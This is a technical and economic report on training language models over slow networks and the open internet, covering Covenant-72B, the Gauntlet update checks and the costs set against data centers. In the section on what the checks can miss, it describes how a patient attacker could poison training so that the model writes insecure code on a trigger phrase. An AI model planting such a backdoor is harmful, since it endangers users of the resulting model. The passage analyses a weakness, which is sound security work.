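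DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than data parallelism does, which is an advantage even on a fast network. In the Google study, the best batch for a 2.4-billion-parameter model was about 3.5 times as large with eight replicas as with data parallelism. But according to the fitted formula, doubling the number of replicas raises the best batch size by only 27%. If the formula holds at that scale, the best batch for 10,000 replicas would be 23 times as large as for one, so each replica would process less than 1/400 as much text per step as a single replica training alone.

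The penalties in Horoi and colleagues' tests probably climbed so fast partly because each replica got a very small share of the batch. They kept the total batch at 524,000 tokens for the smaller model, so each of the 128 replicas trained on two short texts per step.

In the running example, each participant processes 393,000 tokens per step. With 10,000 participants, a batch would have 3.9 billion tokens, and the training text of 1.1 trillion tokens would last 280 steps. Synchronizing every 30 steps, the participants would synchronize nine times in the whole run.

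Giving each participant a tenth as much text would allow ten times as many participants for the same total batch. But a step would take 4 seconds instead of 40, and the exchange after 30 steps would take as long as before. Participants would spend the time saved on computing waiting for the network.

Muon raises the limit. At 3.1 billion parameters, MuLoCo's critical batch size was two to four times DiLoCo's, and it worked well with batches of up to about 8 million tokens, enough for 20 participants like those in the example. The critical batch size also grows with the amount of training data, so a long frontier run could use more replicas than these tests suggest, though probably not thousands of large ones.

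### Signs of trouble in a run

Training a large model both in a data center and over a slow network just to compare the results is too expensive, so engineers have to estimate the loss in quality from indirect signs.

| Sign | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The loss falls smoothly but stays well above that of a matched test run | Poor settings, or too many replicas | Acker and colleagues: a gap of 0.15 to 0.20, then guessing-level scores after fine-tuning |
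| The replicas' predictions grow further apart | Too long an interval | Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues: disagreement of 0.34 at 100 steps and 0.49 at 1,000 (0 means identical) |
| The averaged pseudo-gradient is much shorter than each replica's own | Changes from different replicas cancel out | Thérien and colleagues: more cancellation with more replicas under AdamW |
| The loss climbs after a switch to shorter messages | Too much compression | *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*: loss up 83% with 1 bit per number |
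| The same loss takes more text after the batch grows | A batch past the critical size | *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer*: more total text at the largest batches |
| The loss looks fine but benchmark scores drop | Damage that average loss doesn't show | Janson and colleagues: near-guessing scores after 16-fold compression of activations |

Some of these problems have known remedies. A short exchange between random pairs of replicas cut the disagreement between replicas at 100 steps from 0.34 to 0.22. With 2-bit messages, Thérien and colleagues got severe losses when the levels were evenly spaced, even with error feedback, but much better results when they fitted the levels to the values in each table.

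A sudden jump in the loss is harder to diagnose, because late updates, too large an outer step and an ordinary bad learning rate can all cause it. Turning off the overlap for a few rounds is an easy first test. A brief jump after a replica misses a synchronization is normal.

### Combinations that nobody has tested at scale

A real training run over slow links would combine several methods, but each is usually tested in a separate paper, on different small models. As of early December 2026, these are the largest published comparisons with data parallelism for some of the main candidate methods.

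| Method | Largest comparison | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo with Muon | 15 billion parameters, 16 replicas | Compression at that size |
| DiLoCo with Muon and 4-bit messages | 416 million, 8 replicas | Larger models, more replicas |
| SparseLoCo | 2 billion, 16 replicas | Larger models |
| SparseLoCo with compressed pipelines | 1 billion | Larger models, many replicas |
| IsoLoCo | 512 million, 64 replicas; 178 million, 128 replicas | Strong compression, pipelines, mixtures of experts |
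| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion, 8 learners | More than 16 learners |

The 72-billion-parameter internet run is far larger than any of these, but it has no data center twin, so its compute penalty is unknown.

Multiplying the penalties of individual methods doesn't reliably estimate the penalty of combining them. For example, combining sparse messages with long intervals loses more quality than the two lose separately. Muon and IsoLoCo both even out the directions of an update, so combining them helps less than the sum of their separate gains. Epoch AI expects some untested combinations to fail, but thinks there are enough alternatives that bandwidth won't be the limit.

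The obvious way to estimate how much quality is lost is the Google researchers' method of training matched pairs of models at several small sizes and extrapolating to larger ones. The tests would have to use the whole combination of techniques and the intended number of replicas. That is affordable for 20 replicas. With thousands, even the small models would need such large batches, or so little text per replica, that the results might not predict a large model's quality well.

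## Running over the open internet with participants who leave or cheat

The pre-training methods described so far assume that participants send honest updates. A company can usually rely on that inside its own data centers. Over the internet, participants switch off their machines, fall behind or copy someone else's update to avoid the work. Once the others average in a bad update, it reaches every replica.

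The simplest protection is to approve participants in advance. Prime Intellect did this for INTELLECT-1 in 2024, and Nous Research did it for Consilience in 2025. Covenant AI instead let anyone with suitable hardware join Covenant-72B, which it announced in March 2026. The running example is based on that run.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
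| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Approved participants | Anyone |

### Runs with approved participants

INTELLECT-1 used at most 14 servers with eight H100s each. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people could contribute only by renting GPUs that Prime Intellect had selected. Servers could join and leave without crashing the run. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then took 8.3 minutes to synchronize, which Lidin and colleagues calculate as 82% compute utilization.

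Consilience ran on Psyche, a training network that Nous Research built. A program called the coordinator keeps the list of participants on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. It divides the run into blocks of, for example, 500 steps and pauses briefly between them so newcomers can download the model, either from the model-sharing site Hugging Face or layer by layer from other participants.

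If a participant crashes in the middle of a block, the others stop receiving its results and report this to the coordinator. After enough reports, the coordinator removes the participant and has others train on its share of the text. If too few participants remain, the run pauses.

Psyche also appoints some participants as witnesses, who record whose results arrived. This catches absent participants but not dishonest ones, so Nous Research wanted to give two participants the same work and compare their results. But honest results differ slightly because GPUs don't all round numbers in the same way, and these small differences can change which values the compression selects. A strict comparison would get honest participants expelled, while a lenient one would let an attacker influence the model in small steps. Nous Research called a practical version of this check "still an open problem".

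Nous Research had planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens, and the version that Lidin and colleagues tested had been trained on 6% of that. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company announced that it was moving on to small experiments with training data and to further training of a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance.

### Joining and leaving Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for AI-related work. Bittensor consists of many projects, called subnets, each with its own rules for earning tokens. To join the run, a participant registered on the subnet, opened an online storage account, and published the account's location and a read-only key on the blockchain. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, says participants needed no approval, but needed at least eight B200 GPUs or the equivalent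 to be competitive.

That requirement kept out almost everyone. Cruz, whose company builds a rival system, points out that eight B200s rent for about $50 an hour and calls the run open in its protocol but not in practice.

The run worked in rounds.

1. Participants downloaded their assigned text ahead of time, already converted to tokens.
2. They trained for 30 inner steps, which took 20 minutes.
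3. Each one compressed its pseudo-gradient with SparseLoCo and uploaded the result, about 2 gigabytes, to its own storage account.
4. A validator, a participant that checks the others' work, chose up to 20 of these updates.
5. All participants downloaded the chosen updates and applied their average.

Everyone used the same storage service, Cloudflare's R2, so participants didn't have to connect to each other directly, which home and office firewalls often prevent. The service also stamps each file with its arrival time, so nobody can dispute whether an update was late. But the whole run depends on one company's service. At 2 gigabytes per update, 24 participants store 48 gigabytes per round, or about 300 terabytes over the whole run if nobody deletes anything.

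On average, 24.4 participants submitted an update each round, and the validator used 16.9 of those updates. Covenant AI attracted slightly more participants than it needed, so that a replacement was ready whenever one dropped out. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. The true number may be higher, because Lidin and colleagues counted registrations, and a registration can change owners.

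When participants leave, each training step covers less text, so the run needs more steps to get through the same amount. The learning rate normally falls on a schedule planned for the whole run, and the extra steps disrupt that schedule. Around step 80,000, Covenant AI saw that participation was too low for its schedule and held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps.

A newcomer first needs a recent copy of the model. In the running example, a 16-bit copy takes 38 minutes to download at 500 Mb/s. Meanwhile, the others finish nearly two more rounds, and the newcomer has to download and apply those updates too. Each round's updates take about nine minutes to download, while a round lasts about 21 minutes, so the newcomer catches up after a little over an hour. It would never catch up if each round's updates took longer to download than the round itself lasted.

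### Checking updates with Gauntlet

Covenant AI's checking system, Gauntlet, measures whether a participant's update improves the model. Repeating the participant's training to check it would double the cost, and the results still wouldn't match exactly. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gauntlet worked in an earlier run, which trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

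**Quick checks.** The validator checks that each update arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the participant's parameters with its own. Every round of the earlier run moved each parameter by the same fixed distance, so dividing the average difference by that distance gives roughly the number of rounds the participant is out of step, which was limited to three. Each failed check multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row leave less than a quarter of that part.

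The validator measures the model's loss on a small random batch of text, applies a scaled-down version of one participant's update, and measures the loss again. The drop in loss is the participant's score for that round. This takes little computation because the validator only runs the model forward and doesn't train it.

**Assigned and unassigned text.** A copied update also lowers the loss, so the validator needs another way to detect copying. Each participant must train on its own assigned text, and an update usually helps most on the text that produced it. The validator therefore repeats the loss test on the participant's assigned text and compares the result with the one from unassigned text.

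Suppose participant A's honest update lowers the loss by 0.007 on A's assigned text and by 0.004 on random text, so A gets +1 for that round. Participant B submits a copy of A's update, which lowers the loss by about 0.004 on both B's assigned text and random text. Which of the two reductions is larger is a matter of chance, so B gets +1 about half the time and −1 the rest. Over many rounds, A's average approaches 1 and B's stays near 0.

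**Ranking.** The fall in loss varies a lot from round to round, even for a participant that always does the same thing. The order of the participants within a round is more reliable. The validator therefore compares a few participants at a time (five per round in the earlier run) and updates their ratings with OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. At that rate, each of 24 participants would be compared about once every five rounds.

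A participant's final score is its rating multiplied by its average from the assigned-text test. A persistent copier therefore scores near zero, however good the updates it copies. The participants with the highest scores contribute to the next version of the model.

A participant could still take over the average by multiplying the numbers in its update by a thousand. To prevent this, participants in the earlier run rescaled every update to the same overall size before averaging. Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to their median size.

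Lidin and colleagues tested the ratings in simulations. A participant that trained on twice as much text as the others soon had a clearly higher rating, and one that had fallen three rounds behind soon had a lower one. In the live 1.2-billion-parameter run, the model scored 51.0, 71.4 and 59.2 on three benchmarks, about the same as the 51.0, 71.9 and 58.9 scored by a model trained with ordinary data parallelism. But the model from the live run may have trained on more text, between 100 and 200 billion tokens compared with the other model's 120 billion.

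### Paying participants

The validator subtracts the lowest score from every score, squares the results and sets participants' shares of the subnet's payments in proportion to the squares. If four participants have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the squares are 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the shares are 0%, 7%, 29% and 64%.

Squaring the scores discourages people from splitting their hardware into many weak participants. If scores were proportional to computing power, ten GPUs registered as one participant would have a score of 10, which squares to 100. If the same GPUs were registered separately, each would have a score of 1, and the squares would total 10.

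The payments also encourage participants to improve their software and hardware, which Gauntlet is designed to allow. When participants become faster, Covenant AI shortens the time they have for each round. Participants may also process more text than required or adjust their own training settings, so nobody knows exactly how much text the model was trained on. Covenant AI estimates the total from the number of participants and the expected batch size, with a correction for failed uploads.

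Covenant-72B's token count is uncertain by roughly 10%. The reported averages are 16.9 participants, each processing 393,000 tokens per step, over 6,190 rounds of 30 steps. Multiplying these gives 1.23 trillion tokens, but the reported total is about 1.1 trillion. The correction for failed uploads may explain the difference.

### What the checks can miss

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful update can do damage before the participant's score falls. Limiting the size of each update makes this much less serious, because one update among 17 then has only about a seventeenth of the influence, though an attacker with several registrations would have more.

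A patient attacker is harder to stop. It could train honestly on its assigned text but add a few documents that teach the model a hidden behavior, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Its update would be a normal size and would lower the loss on ordinary text, and a random test batch would almost never contain the phrase. Gauntlet has no check for this. The simulations included a hardworking participant and a late one, but no deliberate attacker. Averaging would weaken the hidden behavior, but an attacker could keep reinforcing it for months.

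Gauntlet also rewards participants for reducing the loss immediately, which isn't always best for the final model. For example, lowering the learning rate usually reduces the loss at once but slows later progress. Participants who adjust their own settings have a reason to lower the learning rate anyway.

The checks also rely on the validator being honest and staying online. Bittensor allows several validators, each of which deposits tokens that it can lose for misconduct. In practice, the one with the largest deposit chose which updates to use and stored the copies of the model that newcomers downloaded, so the run depended on that validator even though anyone could join. Covenant AI reports that validators became unstable during the 72-billion-parameter run, partly because they ran out of memory, and that this instability could leave participants out of sync with each other.

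In June 2025, Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, opened a 15-billion-parameter pipeline run to the public on Bittensor. Cruz writes that it "fell over almost immediately" because of overload and attacks. The company went back to a model a tenth of that size for most of a year, and ran the later Orion-100B test only on machines it had rented.

### How much of the computing was useful

Covenant-72B's reported utilization of 94.5% is hard to reconcile with its connection speeds, as the payload calculation showed. Each participant had to download updates from 17 others, so each exchange should have taken about 680 seconds instead of the reported 70. Utilization would then be about 64%.

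One possible explanation is that the speed limits applied to each GPU rather than each participant. A participant with eight GPUs would then have a connection eight times as fast, and the exchange would take about 85 seconds, close to the reported time. But Lidin and colleagues state the limits per node, which normally means a whole server.

An earlier run with eight billion parameters and 15 participants has the same problem. Its reported transfer time was 12 seconds at the same speeds. If that run compressed its updates in the same way, the transfers should have taken 65 seconds with the speed limits applied to each server, or 8 seconds with them applied to each GPU. So the connections were probably faster than the papers state, though neither paper confirms this.

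Even if the 94.5% figure is correct, it measures only how busy each participant's GPUs were. In an average round, the validator left out 7.5 of the 24.4 updates, either because the round already had 20 or because an update failed the checks. If all 24.4 participants did the full amount of training, only 69% of their work went into the model, and multiplying that by 94.5% gives a goodput of about 65%. The real loss is probably smaller, since a participant that submits a copy may not have trained at all.

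The run also took longer than its rounds account for. At 21 minutes each, 6,190 rounds would take 91 days, but training began on September 12, 2025, and Epoch AI still described it as under way on December 29, 108 days later. Interruptions or longer rounds early in the run could explain the gap.

Epoch AI estimates the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which looks about ten times too high for this run. Twenty participants that each process 393,000 tokens every 40 seconds together perform about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations per second.

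### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with the two earlier internet runs and with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centers, K2 from the research group LLM360 and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. The numbers are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly with no examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | LLaMA-2-70B |
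|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average | 57.7 | 49.0 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
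| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |

Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the three internet models. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Nous Research had deliberately kept it a general base model and not tuned it for benchmarks, but it still did worse than INTELLECT-1 while using about five times the training compute.

Covenant-72B roughly ties K2 and scores slightly below LLaMA-2-70B, which trained in a data center, as K2 did, and on nearly twice as much text. That is a real achievement for a run over the internet, but the models trained on different data, and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Lidin and colleagues attribute Covenant-72B's lower scores mainly to differences in data and training recipe. Those differences could also explain its higher scores, and newer, better-filtered text could hide some of the quality lost to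 the slow network.

The MMLU result illustrates the problem. For only the last 1.3% of the training tokens, Covenant AI switched to a mixture of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and math. This raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. Before the switch, the model scored below both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B.

Covenant AI also trained a chat version, but offline, without the internet participants. It followed instructions better than K2's chat model (64.7 against 45.5 on IFEval) but did worse on grade-school math problems (63.9 against 79.0 on GSM8K).

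Both data center models were far behind the frontier by the time Covenant-72B came out. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a standard model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024 but that might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

### After Covenant-72B

Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after announcing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026) reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly controlling the network and cutting off payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Steeves replies in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) that he has no power to stop payments and had only sold some of his own tokens. He didn't respond to the claim that he controls the network.

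Whoever is right, the dispute exposed a practical weakness of paying for computing with tokens. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours, so anyone earning it had 16% less to spend on the same electricity and rented GPUs.

Other participants restarted the subnet from its public code under the name Teutonic. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain services company, they promised to train a model with a trillion parameters in May 2026. The model they released in August had 8.6 billion parameters.

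Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day contest used in place of joint training. Each participant took the current best model, trained it alone and submitted the result. A validator tested both models on the same texts, and the new one won only if its loss was lower by a statistically reliable margin. This is much easier to police, because the validator compares finished models and doesn't have to judge how anyone trained them. It is also wasteful, since only 203 of 2,163 challengers won.

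Teutonic-I averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, a model eight times its size. But the developers haven't named the training datasets or reported whether the data included benchmark questions. Because each contestant trained alone, the result also provides little evidence about training over slow networks.

Covenant-72B used the most training compute of the internet runs described here. Orion-100B has more parameters, but it stopped after about 1/700 as much compute. Pluralis-8B, which did let outsiders join, used about 1/20 as much as Covenant-72B.

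### Home computers

People with ordinary home computers couldn't take part in any of the three large runs. CrowdGPT, a community project, is trying to change that with a much smaller model. Its *Crowd-v1* describes a model with about 657 million parameters that participants are supposed to download and train together. As of December 2026, the published model contains only random starting values, so it can't yet write coherent text.

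The memory and upload requirements look manageable. By the rule of 16 bytes per parameter, training the model takes about 10.5 GB of memory, which fits on many gaming GPUs. At 60 Mb/s, a full 32-bit update would take almost six minutes to upload, but one compressed as in Covenant-72B would take two to three seconds.

Finding enough useful participants will be harder. Eight B200s do far more work than a gaming GPU, so matching even one Covenant-72B participant would take many home computers. If each computer trains its own replica, adding more of them increases both the quality lost to averaging and the amount each has to download. The validator would also have to check many more strangers, each contributing much less. CrowdGPT hasn't published any training results, and its model description doesn't explain how it will detect bad updates.

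## Comparing the cost with a data center run

Lower cost is one of the main promises of training over the internet. Lidin and colleagues write that it avoids the expensive, tightly connected hardware of data centers and can pool cheaper computers instead. Both savings are possible, but participants must also do extra computing to make up for the slow network, and that can easily cost more than a fast network would have.

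### What a data center run costs

The main costs of a large training run are chips, networking, buildings and power, research staff, and runs that fail or serve only as experiments. The best recent figures are for the data center itself. In an analysis that appears in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the research firm Bernstein estimates that one gigawatt of capacity costs $35 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates $41 billion, and Epoch AI estimates $44 billion. Bernstein gives the most detailed breakdown, with networking, including switches, cables, connectors and network cards, making up 13% of its total.

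Servers wear out faster than buildings, so a fair breakdown compares yearly costs. To get yearly costs for a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI multiplies the price of servers and networking by 0.24 and the price of buildings by 0.13. Both factors include the cost of capital. The table applies these factors to Bernstein's prices and adds electricity at Epoch AI's average of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

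| Item | Price for one gigawatt | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | $13.7 billion | $3.3 billion | 45% |
| Networking | $4.6 billion | $1.1 billion | 15% |
| Other computer hardware | $2.0 billion | $0.5 billion | 6% |
| Buildings, power and cooling equipment | $14.8 billion | $1.9 billion | 26% |
| Electricity | – | $0.6 billion | 8% |

These add up to $7.4 billion a year. Epoch AI's own total, which uses different hardware prices and includes maintenance, taxes, land and water, is $8.5 billion. That total rises to about $13 billion if the servers stay useful for three years and falls to $7 billion if they stay useful for seven.

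Cheaper networking can therefore save at most about 15% of the computing cost. The real saving would be smaller, because every participant still needs fast links between the GPUs in its own servers.

Training over a slow network doesn't reduce the cost of research staff or experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, and networking for 9% to 13%. It later estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and that only a minority of this went into the final training runs of released models. A run over the internet probably needs more engineering than a data center run, because someone has to build the systems that check and pay participants. It probably also needs more small test runs to find settings that work.

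### The cost ratio

Four factors determine whether a scattered run is cheaper than a clustered one:

cost ratio = (price per GPU-hour, scattered ÷ clustered) × compute penalty × (utilization, clustered ÷ scattered) × redundancy

Redundancy is the number of participants who get paid divided by the number whose work goes into the model. The scattered run is cheaper if the result is below 1.

Suppose the compute penalty is 1.5, scattered GPUs are busy 94.5% of the time, and clustered GPUs are busy 100% of the time. At equal GPU prices, the scattered run costs 1.5 × (100 ÷ 94.5) ≈ 1.59 times as much as the clustered run. The scattered run is cheaper only if its GPUs cost less than 1 ÷ 1.59, or about 63%, of the price of clustered ones.

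Covenant-72B averaged 24.4 active participants per round and used updates from 16.9 of them. If all active participants get paid, redundancy is 24.4 ÷ 16.9 ≈ 1.44, and the break-even price falls to 44%.

| Case | Penalty | Scattered utilization | Redundancy | Highest price that breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sites owned by one company | 1.25 | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| The example above | 1.5 | 94.5% | 1 | 63% |
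| Paying for unused updates too | 1.5 | 94.5% | 1.44 | 44% |
| The same, with slower transfers | 1.5 | 64% | 1.44 | 30% |
| 10,000 replicas, by Epoch AI's naive estimate | 6 | 94.5% | 1 | 16% |

The fourth case uses the utilization that Covenant-72B's stated connection speeds imply, instead of the one its developers reported.

Savings on networking alone rarely make a scattered run cheaper than a data center run. If a scattered GPU costs 15% less and is otherwise identical, the run saves money only if the penalty is below 0.945 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.11. A penalty of that size corresponds to a loss about half a percent higher than with data parallelism. In Google's scaling study, DiLoCo stayed within that limit with two or four replicas of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, but not with eight.

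The formula assumes that a clustered run never stops, but the largest ones do. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, ordinary elastic training did useful work 58% of the time, while Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners did useful work 88% of the time. That is about 1.5 times as much, which would cancel out a penalty of 1.5, so the two runs would cost about the same if the GPUs were the same price. The simulation's failure rate was arbitrary, but the comparison suggests that the company with the largest clusters may have the most to gain from splitting them up.

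The comparison also requires equally fast GPUs, because a low hourly price may only reflect slower training. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that one of Google's older H100 services ran 10% slower than average when training a 70-billion-parameter model, and 15% to 20% slower when training mixture-of-experts models. It concluded that customers should pay 10% to 20% less for the service.

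### Rental prices in late 2026

GPU rental prices rose during 2026, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). In the three months to early December, the hourly price of a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 on the index of the data company Ornn and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's index, according to *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Syzov, 2026). *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a third estimate, $9.52. When estimates for the same chip differ by more than 40%, a 15% saving on networking is hard to detect.

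Prices for the same chip with and without fast networking are also hard to find. The nearest thing to a price for a large cluster is SpaceX's rate for Blackwell GPUs, which it rents out by the thousand. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut this rate from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. The two December index prices are 60% and 81% of the new rate, so only the lower one would meet the 63% limit, and neither would meet the 44% limit. The comparison is weak because the contracts differ in length and possibly in the type of Blackwell chip.

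Contract length affects the price far more than the network does. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what customers pay per megawatt of computing under contracts of different lengths. Bernstein's prices imply about 430 GPUs per megawatt, which gives a rough price per GPU-hour.

| Commitment | Price per megawatt per year | Rough price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | $40 million | $10.70 |
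| 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $5.30 |
| 5 years | $9.7 million to $18.7 million | $2.60 to $5.00 |
| Owning the data center (Epoch AI's model) | $8.5 million | $2.30 |

A frontier developer that owns its chips, or has rented them for five years, therefore pays much less than any of the December index prices. With a penalty of 1.5, a scattered B200 would have to cost less than about $1.45 an hour to compete with one the developer owns, but the lowest B200 price on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* in September was $3.06. This is one reason Epoch AI expects frontier companies to keep building their own data centers instead of training over the internet.

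### Idle and older chips

Scattered GPUs can still be cheap if their owners have no better use for them. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply in November 2026. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* then reported, citing brokers, that AI startups had committed to more servers than they needed. The indexes showed little sign of this. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that on-demand prices had dipped once, after new limits on Chinese customers' remote use of chips, and the December prices were still well above September's.

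Leftover servers may cost less than index prices, because their owners would otherwise earn nothing from them. They also come in small blocks in different places, which methods like DiLoCo can combine but ordinary data parallelism can't. Using these servers is probably such methods' best chance of saving money. In early December, the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* listed a single H200 for $0.50 an hour, 86% below the usual price, but a whole run needs hundreds of such offers at once, for months.

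Older chips cost less per hour but not necessarily per operation. In October, customers paid an average of $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. A B200 costs about 2.4 times as much as an H100 on SemiAnalysis's index and, by NVIDIA's specifications, does about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second, so training costs about the same on either chip.

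Older chips are much worse for generating text, which is most of the computing in reinforcement learning. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the best setup with GB300s, a newer Blackwell system, produced about 17 times as many tokens per GPU as the best setup with H100s. B300s, which are the same generation of chip, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November, about four times the price of an H100. If GB300s rented at that price, each token would cost about a quarter as much as on an H100.

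### Gaming GPUs and home electricity

Gaming GPUs are cheap to rent by the hour, but they are also much slower than data center GPUs like the H200. The index that listed the H200 also listed an RTX 3090 at $0.17 an hour and RTX 4090s with extra memory at about $0.46 each. The table divides each hourly price by the number of 16-bit operations the GPU can do in an hour, using NVIDIA's specifications.

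| GPU | Cost per hour | Trillion operations per second | Cost per 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, rented (SemiAnalysis's index) | $6.62 | 2,250 | $0.82 |
| H100, rented | $2.74 | 989 | $0.77 |
| RTX 4090, rented | $0.46 | 165 | $0.77 |
| RTX 3090, rented | $0.17 | 71 | $0.67 |
| B200, owned in a data center | $2.30 | 2,250 | $0.28 |
| RTX 3090 at home, electricity only | $0.09 | 71 | $0.35 |
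| RTX 4090 at home, electricity only | $0.11 | 165 | $0.19 |

The rows for home computers are based on electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and 100 watts for everything besides the GPU. A computer with an RTX 4090 draws about 550 watts, and one with an RTX 3090 about 450. No GPU reaches its specified speed in real training, so the table is only a rough guide to relative cost.

Rented gaming GPUs are only slightly cheaper per operation than a rented B200. The RTX 3090 costs 81% as much and the RTX 4090 94%, and these savings aren't nearly enough to offset a penalty of 1.5. Gaming GPUs also have too little memory for a large model, so participants would have to split each replica into a pipeline and accept any resulting loss of quality.

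Someone who already owns an idle gaming computer pays only for the electricity to run it. On that basis, an RTX 4090 costs 23% as much per operation as a rented B200, well below even the 44% limit. But it costs about two-thirds as much as a B200 that a company owns, slightly above the 63% limit. Donated gaming computers could therefore save money for a group that would otherwise rent GPUs by the hour, but a company with its own data center would gain little or nothing even if it paid only for the electricity.

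The lowest advertised prices are a poor guide to the cost of a long run. GPUTable's lowest price for an RTX 4090 in September was $0.06 an hour, about half the cost of the electricity to run one at home. The cheapest listing for one old gaming card on overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* rose more than twelvefold in one week in November.

### What Covenant-72B cost

Lidin and colleagues don't give the cost of Covenant-72B in dollars, but their figures are enough for an estimate.

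1. The final version of the model is from round 6,190. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the run lasted about 2,180 hours.
2. On average, the run used updates from 16.9 participants with eight B200s each, or about 135 GPUs. That makes 295,000 B200-hours.
3. Counting all 24.4 active participants, it makes 426,000 B200-hours.

Estimating the number of rounds from the 1.1 trillion training tokens gives only about 5,500 rounds, which works out to about 260,000 B200-hours in step 2. Some participants also had more than eight GPUs, which would raise the total.

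| Hours counted | At $6.62 an hour | At $8.92 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Only participants whose updates were used | $2.0 million | $2.6 million |
| All active participants | $2.8 million | $3.8 million |

At December 2026 prices, the computing would therefore cost about $2 million to $4 million. The participants probably paid less, because they did much of the work before prices rose in 2026. The estimate leaves out researchers, validators, storage, earlier test runs and the chat version.

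Spheron, a GPU rental company, priced the training of a 70-billion-parameter model in a data center at $41.4 million with H200s. At its rate of $5.915 per GPU-hour, that is 7 million GPU-hours, the number Meta reported for Llama 3.1 70B. Spheron's price with B200s is $52.5 million, but Spheron assumes a B200 needs as many hours as Meta's older H100s did.

Most of the difference from Covenant-72B is due to the amount of text. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 14 times as many. For Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens, Meta's cluster would have needed about 510,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million at $2.74 an hour. Covenant-72B's computing would cost 1.4 to 2.7 times as much, before accounting for any compute penalty. Different chips and price indexes make this ratio uncertain, but the figures contain no evidence that the internet run was cheaper.

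### Who pays for donated computing

Volunteers still pay for electricity. Running an RTX 4090 at home for 40 days, the length of the Pluralis-8B run, would use about 530 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $106 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Volunteers also give up what they could have earned by renting out the computer. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that one rental marketplace, Salad, has more than 60,000 gaming GPUs active each day. These marketplaces mostly run small models instead of training them, and their profitability is unproven, so for many owners the lost income may be close to zero.

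Paying participants in tokens moves the cost to other people. Bittensor pays in newly created TAO, which dilutes existing holdings. When a participant sells TAO to cover the rent on eight B200s, the buyer is in effect paying for the training. The developer's own bill can be very small, although the GPUs cost as much as they would anywhere else.

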